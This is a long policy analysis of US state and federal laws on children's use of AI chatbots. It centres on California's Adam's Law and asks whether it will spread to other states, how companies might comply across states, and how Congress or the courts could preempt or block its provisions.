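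The bill's wording doesn't obviously come from California either. Its definition depends partly on whether a chatbot keeps up a dialogue about personal matters, a test that also appears in Oregon's law. The Future of Privacy Forum had listed SB 760 by March, so any resemblance to the final version of Adam's Law is a coincidence or comes from a common source.

The two chambers of Pennsylvania's legislature passed different chatbot bills. By August, the Senate had passed SB 1090, sponsored by Republican Tracy Pennycuick, which would require a chatbot to remind children every three hours that it isn't human. On September 28, the House passed a bill from Democrat Melissa Shusterman by 133 votes to 70, with 30 Republicans in favour. *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026) describes the House bill's crisis protocols, disclosures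 and fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation, all of which the attorney general would enforce.

Shusterman's bill almost certainly existed before Newsom signed SB 1119. The House voted on it 18 days after the signing, but the chamber had held no voting session for two and a half months. The newspaper's account of the bill mentions no audit and no duty to notify parents. Jason Ortitay, the leading Republican on the committee that handled the bill, complained that a company covered by it would have to know each user's age and would end up "collect[ing] more information on everyone". Privacy groups make the same objection to California's law, though Ortitay also called the bill "an important start".

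Pennsylvania's two-year session ended on November 30. There seems to be no report that either bill reached the governor, and any bill not passed by then must start again in 2027. Shusterman could then introduce the same text or rewrite it using Adam's Law as a reference.

### Which model is spreading?

The table separates A5607 from the bills that predate California's law. It includes Pennsylvania's House bill, even though the session has ended, because the bill is a likely starting point for 2027.

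| Bill | Introduced | Status | Outside audit | Duty to determine age | Notice to parents | Link to California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 | October 5, after the signing | In its second Assembly committee in mid-November | No; monthly self-assessment | No | No; the model it follows requires consent for known children | None; follows the People-First model |
| New Jersey A5090 | May | In committee in mid-November | None reported | None reported | None reported | None apparent |
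| New Jersey A4732 | By March | In its second Assembly committee | No | No | No | None apparent |
| Michigan SB 760 | By March | Passed the Senate; awaiting a House vote | No | Yes | No parental tools | Similar age duty, but different definition |
| Pennsylvania, Shusterman's bill | Almost certainly before September 10 | Passed the House; session over | None reported | Yes, according to Ortitay | None reported | None apparent |

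Oregon's family of laws is the one that is spreading. It has the most states, support from both parties, and duties cheap enough for large companies to accept. New York's ban has no known copy yet, although other states have followed New York before. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* credits the state's law on the most powerful AI models with shaping similar bills elsewhere. The People-First model has only one bill, which has cleared one committee.

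California's older law, SB 243, may have had more influence on other states than Adam's Law. Eleven of the 16 signed laws that Gluck and Fryc listed in August use a three-hour interval for reminders, as SB 243 does, though New York adopted that interval first. Adam's Law removes SB 243's three-hour reminder for children as similar reminders take effect in several other states.

The new law will face resistance even from people who like parts of it. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the technology think tank ITIF, recommends parental controls and narrow safeguards but opposes age verification. A legislature that followed this advice might copy California's parental settings and leave out its age rule. The settings would then protect only children who admitted their age or whose parents had already set up an account.

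Legislators in other states could well copy some of California's law in 2027. They will have an enacted text to work from, OpenAI supports it, and Senator Padilla wants California to "set standards that can impact" the rest of the country. A one-hour session limit, a choice between checking ages and protecting everyone, or an audit every two years for companies with $500 million in revenue would be evidence of copying. Rules against romance, secrecy and excessive praise would be much weaker evidence, because a state could have taken those from Georgia.

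## Would companies apply California's rules in every state?

Companies will probably apply some of Adam's Law nationwide and the rest only in California. Testing a chatbot for risks helps children in every state at little extra cost, but a company can switch on a time limit only for Californians. A company that wanted a single children's version for the whole country would have to take many of its conduct rules from New York, whose list is stricter. No large operator seems to have publicly promised to follow Adam's Law outside California.

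### Why one state's rule can spread

The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and manufacturers that had to meet them there had less reason to resist them elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor who studied the same effect in European regulation, stressed that it occurs only when selling different versions in different places is difficult or expensive. That condition matters a great deal for software.

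The state must also be too large for companies to abandon, and its rule must be strict enough that a product built to comply with it is legal everywhere else. California is easily large enough, since about one American in nine lives there. The cost of separate versions is harder to judge.

Suppose a chatbot has five million child users in the United States, 600,000 of them in California, and a separate California version costs $1 million a year to maintain. If the two-hour daily limit loses the company $1 a year per child, extending it to the other 4.4 million children would cost $4.4 million, so the company would apply it only in California. If the loss is only 10 cents per child, extending the limit would cost $440,000, so a single national version would be cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show why companies would more readily extend a duty with a fixed cost to other states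 than one that loses them money on every child.

The trade group CCIA told Georgia's governor in its *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026) that regulating digital services within one state can have a "nationwide impact" on its members. But CCIA was asking for a veto, so it had an interest in making one state's law sound burdensome everywhere.

Lawsuits give companies another reason to extend protections to other states. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January under state laws on privacy and unfair business practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). If a company gives a safeguard to children in California but not in Kentucky, Kentucky's lawyers can use the California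 version as evidence that a safer design was available.

### One privacy law, two responses

Companies faced this choice with the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020. The law gave Californians the right to see and delete the data companies hold about them and to stop its sale. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to customers throughout the United States. It had already offered the main rights in Europe's privacy law to customers worldwide, so it had most of the necessary tools.

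Facebook confined its response to California. In July 2020, it introduced a setting called Limited Data Use, which restricted how it processed information that businesses sent it about people in that state. Facebook earned its money from targeted advertising, so extending the restriction to other states would presumably have reduced its revenue.

A homework assistant that charges a monthly fee is closer to Microsoft's position, because it loses little if a child logs off after an hour, while a romance app that sells extra messages is closer to Facebook's. The companies with the strongest financial reason to keep children talking are therefore the least likely to adopt the rules voluntarily.

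### Which duties would spread?

| Duty under Adam's Law | Can a company confine it to California? | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Hardly, if the same chatbot serves every state | National |
| Child safety audit | Only if its controls for California are separate | National where the controls are shared |
| Conduct rules | Yes, with separate instructions or filters | Mostly national at large companies |
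| Crisis protocol | Yes, but it would save little | National |
| Time limits | Easily | California, unless children rarely reach them |
| Memory and notification defaults | Easily | California |
| Limits on advertising and use of data | Easily | California, at companies that profit from the data |
| Age determination | Partly, because the age signal depends on Apple and Google | California and other states that require checks |

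The risk assessment is the requirement most likely to benefit children in other states. If a company finds that its new model gives dieting tips to simulated 14-year-olds, that finding applies in Ohio too. Whether children in Ohio benefit depends on how the company fixes the problem. Retraining the model would change it for everyone, but the company could instead add a filter or hidden instructions that apply only to children in California.

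Companies face the same choice with the conduct rules. Writing separate instructions for different states takes almost no effort, but a company would have to retest each version whenever it changed the model. It would also risk a reporter comparing what its chatbot told two 13-year-olds in different states.

Time limits are much easier to apply in only one state. California's and New York's laws both depend on where the user is: Adam's Law covers chatbots made available to "a user in the state", and the New York State Senate's text excludes users who are physically outside New York. A company could estimate location from a user's internet address or phone, though it would make some mistakes near borders. A boy who lives in Jersey City and attends school in Manhattan might also switch versions twice a day. These problems are a reason to treat neighbouring states alike, but they don't require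 a company to extend California's limits to Ohio.

OpenAI might lose little by applying the limits in every state anyway. According to Forlini, it told California's policymakers that most teenagers use its technology to work on specific projects. If so, few would chat for two hours a day, although those who did might be cut off in the middle of their homework.

A chatbot company doesn't fully control the age signal, because Apple and Google would have to send it to apps in other states. They have the means to do so. In 2025, Apple introduced a tool that lets apps ask for a user's age range. But families can choose not to share it, which makes the signal less reliable than California's compulsory one.

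Voluntary protections can also become partly enforceable. Parents in every state will be able to read the child safety policies that California requires operators to publish. If a policy described a safeguard without mentioning that it worked only in California, Ohio's attorney general could argue that the company had deceived Ohio's parents.

### One design for five states

A company could come close to satisfying all five states with a single children's version. It would have to:

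- give this version to everyone until an age check that New York accepts shows that the user is an adult;
- avoid opinions, flattery and claims of a personal or professional relationship, as New York requires;
- take reasonable measures against attempts to diagnose a child (California), unpredictable rewards (Georgia) and false statements about training data (Oregon);
- disclose that it is AI at the start of each session and every hour, for Georgia, and remind children to take breaks, for Oregon;
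- apply California's time limits and let a linked parent change them;
- detect suicidal statements, refer the child to a crisis line and follow up if the statements continue;
- publish the number of crisis referrals each year, for Oregon and Georgia.

California's and New York's rules conflict mainly over memory. In the chaptered text that CalMatters reproduces, parental controls "shall enable the parent to adjust each default setting", including the one that turns memory off. New York bans chatbots from using health information or personal matters from an earlier session, and a parent can't lift the ban. Suppose a mother wants a chatbot to remember that her daughter's grandfather has died, so that it won't suggest calling him. She can switch memory on in California, but in New York the chatbot can't use what the girl told it the day before.

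A company could offer children a chatbot without memory in every state and argue that California parents then have nothing to adjust. That argument is plausible, but the statute's wording gives a prosecutor some basis for demanding a parental switch for memory anyway. Offering the switch in California and disabling it in New York would be safer, but the company would then need a different design for each state.

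The texts from the Oregon and Georgia legislatures both require a further response to repeated signs of crisis, but a chatbot that can't use earlier sessions would recognise repetition only within one conversation.

A version built for New York might fall outside Oregon's and Georgia's laws because it wouldn't remember the user or ask unprompted emotional questions, and those laws cover only chatbots that do both. If the adult version met the definition, officials could argue that the law covers the product as a whole. But if that argument failed, the chatbot laws would not require the company to have a crisis protocol for children in those states.

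New Jersey's Kids Code adds requirements for a chatbot only if it is inside a social network that the law covers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the law restricts algorithmic recommendations to children, which might affect a chatbot that suggests videos. According to the State of New Jersey's announcement, the law also limits the data companies can collect and retain. A company would have to reconcile those limits with California's requirement to keep certain conversations about self-harm for at least three years.

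Vague wording makes it riskier to use one design in every state. CCIA's *Comments on NY S 9051* (2026) objected that the January draft's ban on simulating "companionship or an interpersonal relationship" could cover a wellness app that answers questions about a user's goals. In the final law, that phrase applies only to features that the attorney general adds by regulation, so a company might finish its New York version and then have to change it.

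Timing also favours New York's rules, because they take effect first. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, called the turnaround short. By July, many companies will probably have a common children's version with a few settings that vary by state. If a company extended that version to Ohio, children there would get New York's rules on flattery and opinions, plus any of California's rules that were cheap to include.

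### What companies have done so far

OpenAI has gone furthest in supporting the law. But O'Leary's prediction that the law will set the standard doesn't commit OpenAI to limiting a child in Ohio to two hours a day. OpenAI made its parental controls available to ChatGPT users generally in 2025, which shows that it will offer some protections everywhere without being legally required to. The controls reported in August 2026 didn't include a daily time limit. If OpenAI introduces one in July 2027 for children in every state, that will be good evidence that California's rules are spreading through companies' own choices.

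In 2025 Google began offering Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage with Family Link, its parental control service. Family Link already has screen-time tools, so Google could extend some of California's settings to other states more cheaply than a start-up could. Google also makes Android, so it can influence whether other companies receive age signals outside California. It doesn't seem to have announced a national policy on the settings or the signals.

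Meta and Character.AI responded to public pressure and lawsuits by restricting children's access to their chatbots. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. Bloomberg Government reported in February that both companies had banned children from their chatbots, but Meta's ban covered only its AI characters, and teenagers kept access to its general assistant. Meta described the ban as a pause until it had a new version ready.

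Neither company limited its ban to California, and both acted months before Newsom signed Adam's Law. Their decisions show that a company will sometimes adopt one policy for the whole country, but both chose to exclude children, which Adam's Law permits and makes more attractive.

### Anthropic and the exclusion of children

Adam's Law applies most of its duties only to an operator that admits children after determining users' ages. Any company can avoid those duties by excluding children. Eichen and Leong explain that its only remaining duties are then to comply with the age rule and publish a description of how it does so. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18 on its chatbot, Claude, but Forlini overstates the company's exemption in writing that it "was able to negotiate out of having to abide by the bill".

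The age rule could still change Claude considerably. Under California's draft regulations, a company can't rely on users to state their own age or on terms of service that exclude children. Anthropic can use the age signal in its phone app, but it will need another method for many people who use Claude only in a browser. Public prosecutors can seek penalties if Anthropic breaks the rule. Adults in California may therefore have to prove their age to use Claude, even though it isn't meant for children.

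Anthropic's exclusion applies only to its own chatbot. Since 2024, it has allowed other companies to build products for children on its models if they add safeguards. A company that offered children in California a companion chatbot built on Claude would count as the operator and have to give them the full set of protections.

For a small company, the obvious choice may be to exclude children. Suppose a companion app has 20,000 child users in California and earns $10 a year from each, or $200,000 in total. A single careless violation affecting all of them could bring a penalty of up to $100 million. Even if a judge imposed only 1% of that, the penalty would equal five years of revenue from those children. The company could avoid age checks only by giving every user the children's version, which would probably drive away many adults. If it checks ages instead, turning children away costs little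 beyond the lost revenue.

New York's law creates a similar incentive to exclude children. The largest assistants will probably keep admitting them, since OpenAI and Google can easily afford audits and have strong reasons to keep students who may become paying customers as adults. Smaller educational services have less money for compliance. If they exclude children, children could be left with chatbots from only a few very large companies.

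Whether that would be a loss depends on the product. Many parents would be glad if a romantic role-play app barred their children, and a one-hour limit wouldn't make such an app suitable for a 13-year-old. But barring a student from a good programming tutor that poses little risk wouldn't make her safer, and she might switch to a worse chatbot that doesn't check her age.

Announcing a nationwide ban on children also costs a company less than enforcing one. In California, a company that bars children will need an age check that meets the state's standard. In a state without such a rule, it could rely on its terms of service and a box that says "I am over 18", which a 15-year-old can tick.

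## Could Congress or the courts replace or block the California model?

Congress could override Adam's Law with a weaker national rule, but the main children's bill it is considering would let stricter state laws stand. That bill has passed only the House and will expire unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A general bill overriding state AI laws would be a greater threat to Adam's Law, although President Trump has said such a bill should spare laws on child safety. Courts are more likely to strike down parts of Adam's Law than all of it, and its limits on flattery and emotional language are the most vulnerable.

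### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress can set a minimum standard, called a floor, and let states demand more. It can also set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules.

The version of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, that a House committee narrowly approved in March would have overridden state laws covering similar ground, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The committee's Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, then negotiated a new text with its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, and the House passed it 267 to 117 on June 29. Pallone called the new text "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

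The new text overrides a state law only where the two conflict, and it preserves laws that give children greater protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts usually find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

The KIDS Act would require a chatbot to advise a child to take a break after three hours of continuous use, while California limits a session to one hour by default. If the federal law set a floor, a child in California would still reach the limit after an hour, while a child in Ohio would be advised to take a break after three. If it set a ceiling, California's limit could disappear, and both children would get only the advice. A ceiling could also end California's audits without replacing them.

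Adam's Law should fit easily on top of federal minimum standards. Under the chaptered text on GovBuddy's page, the law never requires an operator to violate federal law, which rules out most direct conflicts. A company could still argue that California's age checks obstruct a deliberate choice by Congress, because the KIDS Act protects children only if a company knows or should have known that they are underage. The clause preserving stronger state laws is a good answer to that argument.

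Companies gain less from a federal minimum standard, because they would have to follow it as well as the rules of California, New York and other states. The law firm Pillsbury warned them not to assume that the KIDS Act would create a single national standard.

### What the federal bills would require

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit | User's age | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
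| Adam's Law | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Every two years, for the largest operators | Determine it, or protect everyone | Only a parent can change the defaults; crisis alerts optional |
| KIDS Act, chatbot title | Passed the House; no Senate vote reported | None | Rules apply if the company knows or should have known | None |
| GUARD Act | On the Senate calendar since May; no vote reported | None reported | Age verification | None reported |
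| Senate Commerce Committee's package | Left committee in August; no floor vote reported | None reported for chatbots | None reported for chatbots | "Family accounts" for managing a child's use |

The KIDS Act's chatbot title is far weaker than Adam's Law. It would stop a chatbot from falsely telling a child that it is a licensed professional. Companies would have to disclose that the chatbot is AI, provide crisis-line details when a child brings up suicide, and have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation, gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol. The title does not restrict flattery, simulated romance or encouragement of self-harm. Roll Call reported that the bill requires parental controls for chatbots, but the chatbot title in the June 22 compromise text contains none.

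The same bill would require independent annual audits of social networks, but not of chatbots. The auditor would have to report how many children use the service, how long they spend on it, and how often families use its safeguards and parental tools. California's audits don't have to include any of those figures. Congress could regulate chatbots more strictly by extending this requirement to them.

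The GUARD Act would instead ban "AI companions" for anyone under 18. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with children or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* puts the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 per violation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30. Its supporters range from Tom Cotton, a conservative Republican, to Richard Durbin, a senior Democrat, according to the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). But the tracking site Bill Sponsor shows no floor vote since the bill reached the calendar on May 11.

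If the GUARD Act passed as a minimum standard that states could exceed, romance apps would have to exclude children nationwide, which would exempt them from most of the duties in Adam's Law. General assistants outside the federal ban would still have to follow the California rules. It is uncertain whether the act would leave state laws in place, since MultiState warned that it could "potentially preempt" them.

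The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package on August 5 that comes closest to California's approach to parental controls. It would require AI companies to create accounts that let parents manage a child's access to chatbots (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). Another bill, from Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff, would set up a "comprehensive federal framework" for chatbots and children (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Schiff represents California, but the bill dates from June, before the state had settled on the final text of Adam's Law.

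The House and Senate disagree mainly about social media. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to children, while the House bill would require only reasonable policies. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. This disagreement could prevent chatbot rules that few members oppose from passing.

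### Bills that would override state AI laws

Some members of Congress want to limit state AI laws in general. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes those laws as "related to AI development". Adam's Law mostly regulates a finished product, but a company could argue that requiring a risk assessment before release regulates development too.

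In September, the Senate was negotiating a more ambitious bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published on September 14.

A deal could combine online safety rules with preemption of state AI laws. In June, the White House offered to support federal online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles most children's online safety bills, also favours broad preemption (Children and Screens, *Policy Update July 2026*, 2026). The Record reported that most Republicans support broad preemption and Democrats don't, so a bill would probably need concessions to get the 60 votes that most legislation needs in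 the Senate. An exception for child safety would be one of the easiest concessions to offer.

Even that exception might not fully protect California's audits. AB 1405, which creates the state's registry of AI auditors, covers audits of many kinds of AI system, so it isn't obviously a child safety law. If Congress overrode AB 1405 and spared Adam's Law, large companies would still have to commission audits, but most of the rules on auditors' independence would no longer apply. California could prevent this by putting the independence rules back into Adam's Law.

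### The Trump administration's exception

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress, but said it should not override state laws on child safety.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were "increasingly" legislating on AI six months after Trump's order. A White House framework released in March endorsed parental controls and protections for children against sexually explicit and self-harm content, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

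The administration doesn't appear to have sued over any state's law on children's chatbots. The order's wording wouldn't rule out a suit, because the exception appears only in the instructions for the proposal to Congress, not in those for the task force. But suing to overturn a law that stops chatbots from flirting with 14-year-olds would be politically unattractive, especially for a president who has asked Congress to leave such laws alone.

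The exception would protect Adam's Law from a general AI bill if Congress followed the president's advice, but a federal children's law that barred stricter state rules could still replace California's. Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported that the White House was trying to unite Congress behind overriding "some" state AI laws. If Congress passed federal children's rules, their details would matter more to California than the promise to spare state ones.

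### Who has gone to court

No lawsuit against Adam's Law seems to have been reported by early December, and Levy's account of the New York signing mentions no plan to challenge that state's law. New York's law is the more likely target because it takes effect in January, its bans are stricter, and OpenAI didn't help write it. The big AI companies worked on Adam's Law and might find it embarrassing to attack, but a trade association or the maker of a small companion app could sue.

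Technology companies are already fighting California's other children's laws. In November, Google, Meta and TikTok challenged a ban on personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16, arguing that it overrides their editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that they also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defence should be weaker for a chatbot company, because its own system writes the replies.

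In a separate case, the trade group NetChoice is challenging a California law that requires mental health warning labels on social media. NetChoice says the labels force companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. If NetChoice wins, chatbot companies could cite the ruling to challenge some of the notices they must show children. A notice that a chatbot is AI should be easier to defend in court than a mental health warning, since nobody disputes that it is true.

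### Can a state make adults prove their age?

The best precedent for age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law requiring websites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to children. Children have no right to see that material, and the majority treated the age check as an incidental burden on adults, who have a right to see most of it. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

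That reasoning supports an age check on a chatbot that sells sexual role-play. It applies less well to a general assistant, because children have a right to read about photosynthesis or the French Revolution. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied strict scrutiny to limits on children's access to online platforms when obscenity was not at issue. Under that test, the state must show that its law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

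California can reply that an adult who refuses an age check may still be able to use the children's version, an argument Texas didn't need. But that version is more limited, so a court could still decide that the law burdens adults' speech.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has postponed this question. In September 2025, it ruled on SB 976, California's law on addictive social media feeds. The judges rejected NetChoice's attempt to block the feed restrictions as a whole but blocked a rule on displaying "like" counts because it singled out particular content. They declined to rule on age checks because the checks had not started and the state had not finished its regulations.

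SB 976's age checks are due to start on January 1, 2027, and Adam's Law borrows their standard for users without an age signal. A company could therefore undermine part of Adam's Law by persuading a court to block SB 976's checks. Operators would still receive age signals from phones, but they might have no legal standard for determining the age of a teenager using a browser. California could reduce this risk by writing a separate standard into Adam's Law.

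### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The rules on what chatbots say depend on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment, which no appeals court seems to have decided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling on appeal.

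Companies can argue that their chatbots' replies consist of words, that employees shape those words through training, and that users have a right to receive them even if a chatbot has no rights of its own. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children because games are speech and the state hadn't proved that they cause real harm. A company would argue that a story told by a chatbot deserves as much protection as one told by a game.

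States can answer that nobody at the company chose the specific sentences a chatbot sends to a child. When the Supreme Court considered social media feeds in 2024, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether decisions made by AI reflect human expression. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that in August a federal judge in California again refused to block the state's rules on algorithmic feeds, ruling that algorithms which predict what users will find "interesting" aren't protected speech. That ruling helps California, but a chatbot's writing is harder to describe as a mechanical process than a feed's choice of the next video.

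Courts will probably give chatbot replies at least some free-speech protection, because otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. A rule against flattery or claims of consciousness would then be hard to defend, because it restricts what the chatbot says. California would have to prove that such statements harm children and that a milder measure, such as parental controls, wouldn't work. It could prove this much more easily for encouragement of suicide than for excessive praise.

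### Which provisions are most exposed?

A 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling also casts doubt on Adam's Law's risk assessment requirement, even though it looks purely administrative. The court ruled that California probably couldn't make online businesses assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content, because this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects and act as censors for the state. Adam's Law should be easier to defend because its assessment covers the company's own product and doesn't go to the government. But assessing "severe psychological harm" from a chatbot still largely means judging what the chatbot says.

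The table ranks the main provisions by how likely a court seems to block them.

| Provision | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's ban on opinions and flattery | High | It restricts harmless replies and makes no allowance for reasonable precautions |
| California's rules on praise, emotional reliance and claims of consciousness | High | They depend on what the chatbot says, and some terms are vague |
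| Age determination | Medium | It burdens adults, but companies can protect everyone instead |
| Risk assessment and child safety policy | Medium | The Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling covered a similar duty |
| Time limits and notification defaults | Medium | They apply whatever the subject, but restrict children's access to lawful speech |
| Child safety audit | Medium to low | It examines a company's controls, though the company must publish a summary |
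| Rules against encouraging suicide or self-harm | Medium to low | They restrict content, but the state's interest is very strong |
| Notices that the chatbot is AI; crisis referrals | Low | They are short and factual |
| Rules on obscene and sexual abuse material | Low | The First Amendment gives such material little or no protection |

Adam's Law has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court invalidates one provision. A judge could therefore strike down the flattery rule and leave the time limits and audits in place, so a single defect probably would not invalidate the whole law.

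However, the clause can't change the fact that most of the law's duties begin only "once age has been determined". If a court blocked the age rule, companies could argue that almost nothing else in the law applied to them.

A similar problem arises because Adam's Law replaces rules in SB 243, and a court could block the new rules without restoring the old ones. California's children would then have fewer protections against chatbots than they had in 2026. The legislature could prevent this by providing that the old rules return if a court blocks the new ones.

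The First Amendment limits Congress as much as it limits the states, so a federal copy of the flattery rule would face the same challenge. It doesn't limit private companies, so OpenAI could keep a rule against excessive praise in every state even if a court barred California from requiring one. Voluntary adoption by companies may therefore be the safest way to apply the conduct rules most vulnerable to legal challenge nationwide.

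### Eight states against OpenAI

A lawsuit could also set common rules. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October don't need a chatbot statute because they rely on consumer protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive practices in any business.

If the states won, a judge could order OpenAI to change ChatGPT for their residents. That would probably take years, and each state would have to prove a violation of its own law. The order would also have to address the violations proved, so a finding that OpenAI had exaggerated its safeguards might lead to more honest advertising rather than a two-hour limit.

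A settlement could come sooner and cover much more. In 1998, the largest American cigarette companies settled with 46 states and agreed to stop using cartoon characters and most outdoor advertisements, though Congress had passed no such rules. Three years later, the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's limits on outdoor tobacco advertising, partly on First Amendment grounds. The companies had therefore accepted by contract some restrictions that a state might not have been able to impose by law.

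OpenAI could do the same with the parts of Adam's Law that are hardest to defend in court. It must build California's time limits, parental controls and conduct rules by July 2027 anyway, so extending them to eight more states would require little extra engineering. The attorneys general could enforce the agreement, which would make it much stronger than a voluntary policy. They might also demand more than California did, such as audits open to regulators, which 42 attorneys general requested in 2025.

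Such a settlement would bind only OpenAI. Other large companies might adopt its terms to avoid being sued next, but a small romance app has less reason to expect a lawsuit from eight states. A federal ceiling could also weaken the states' position if it covered general consumer protection laws as well as AI laws. The KIDS Act avoids much of that risk by preserving state contract, injury and product liability law, and stronger state protections for children.
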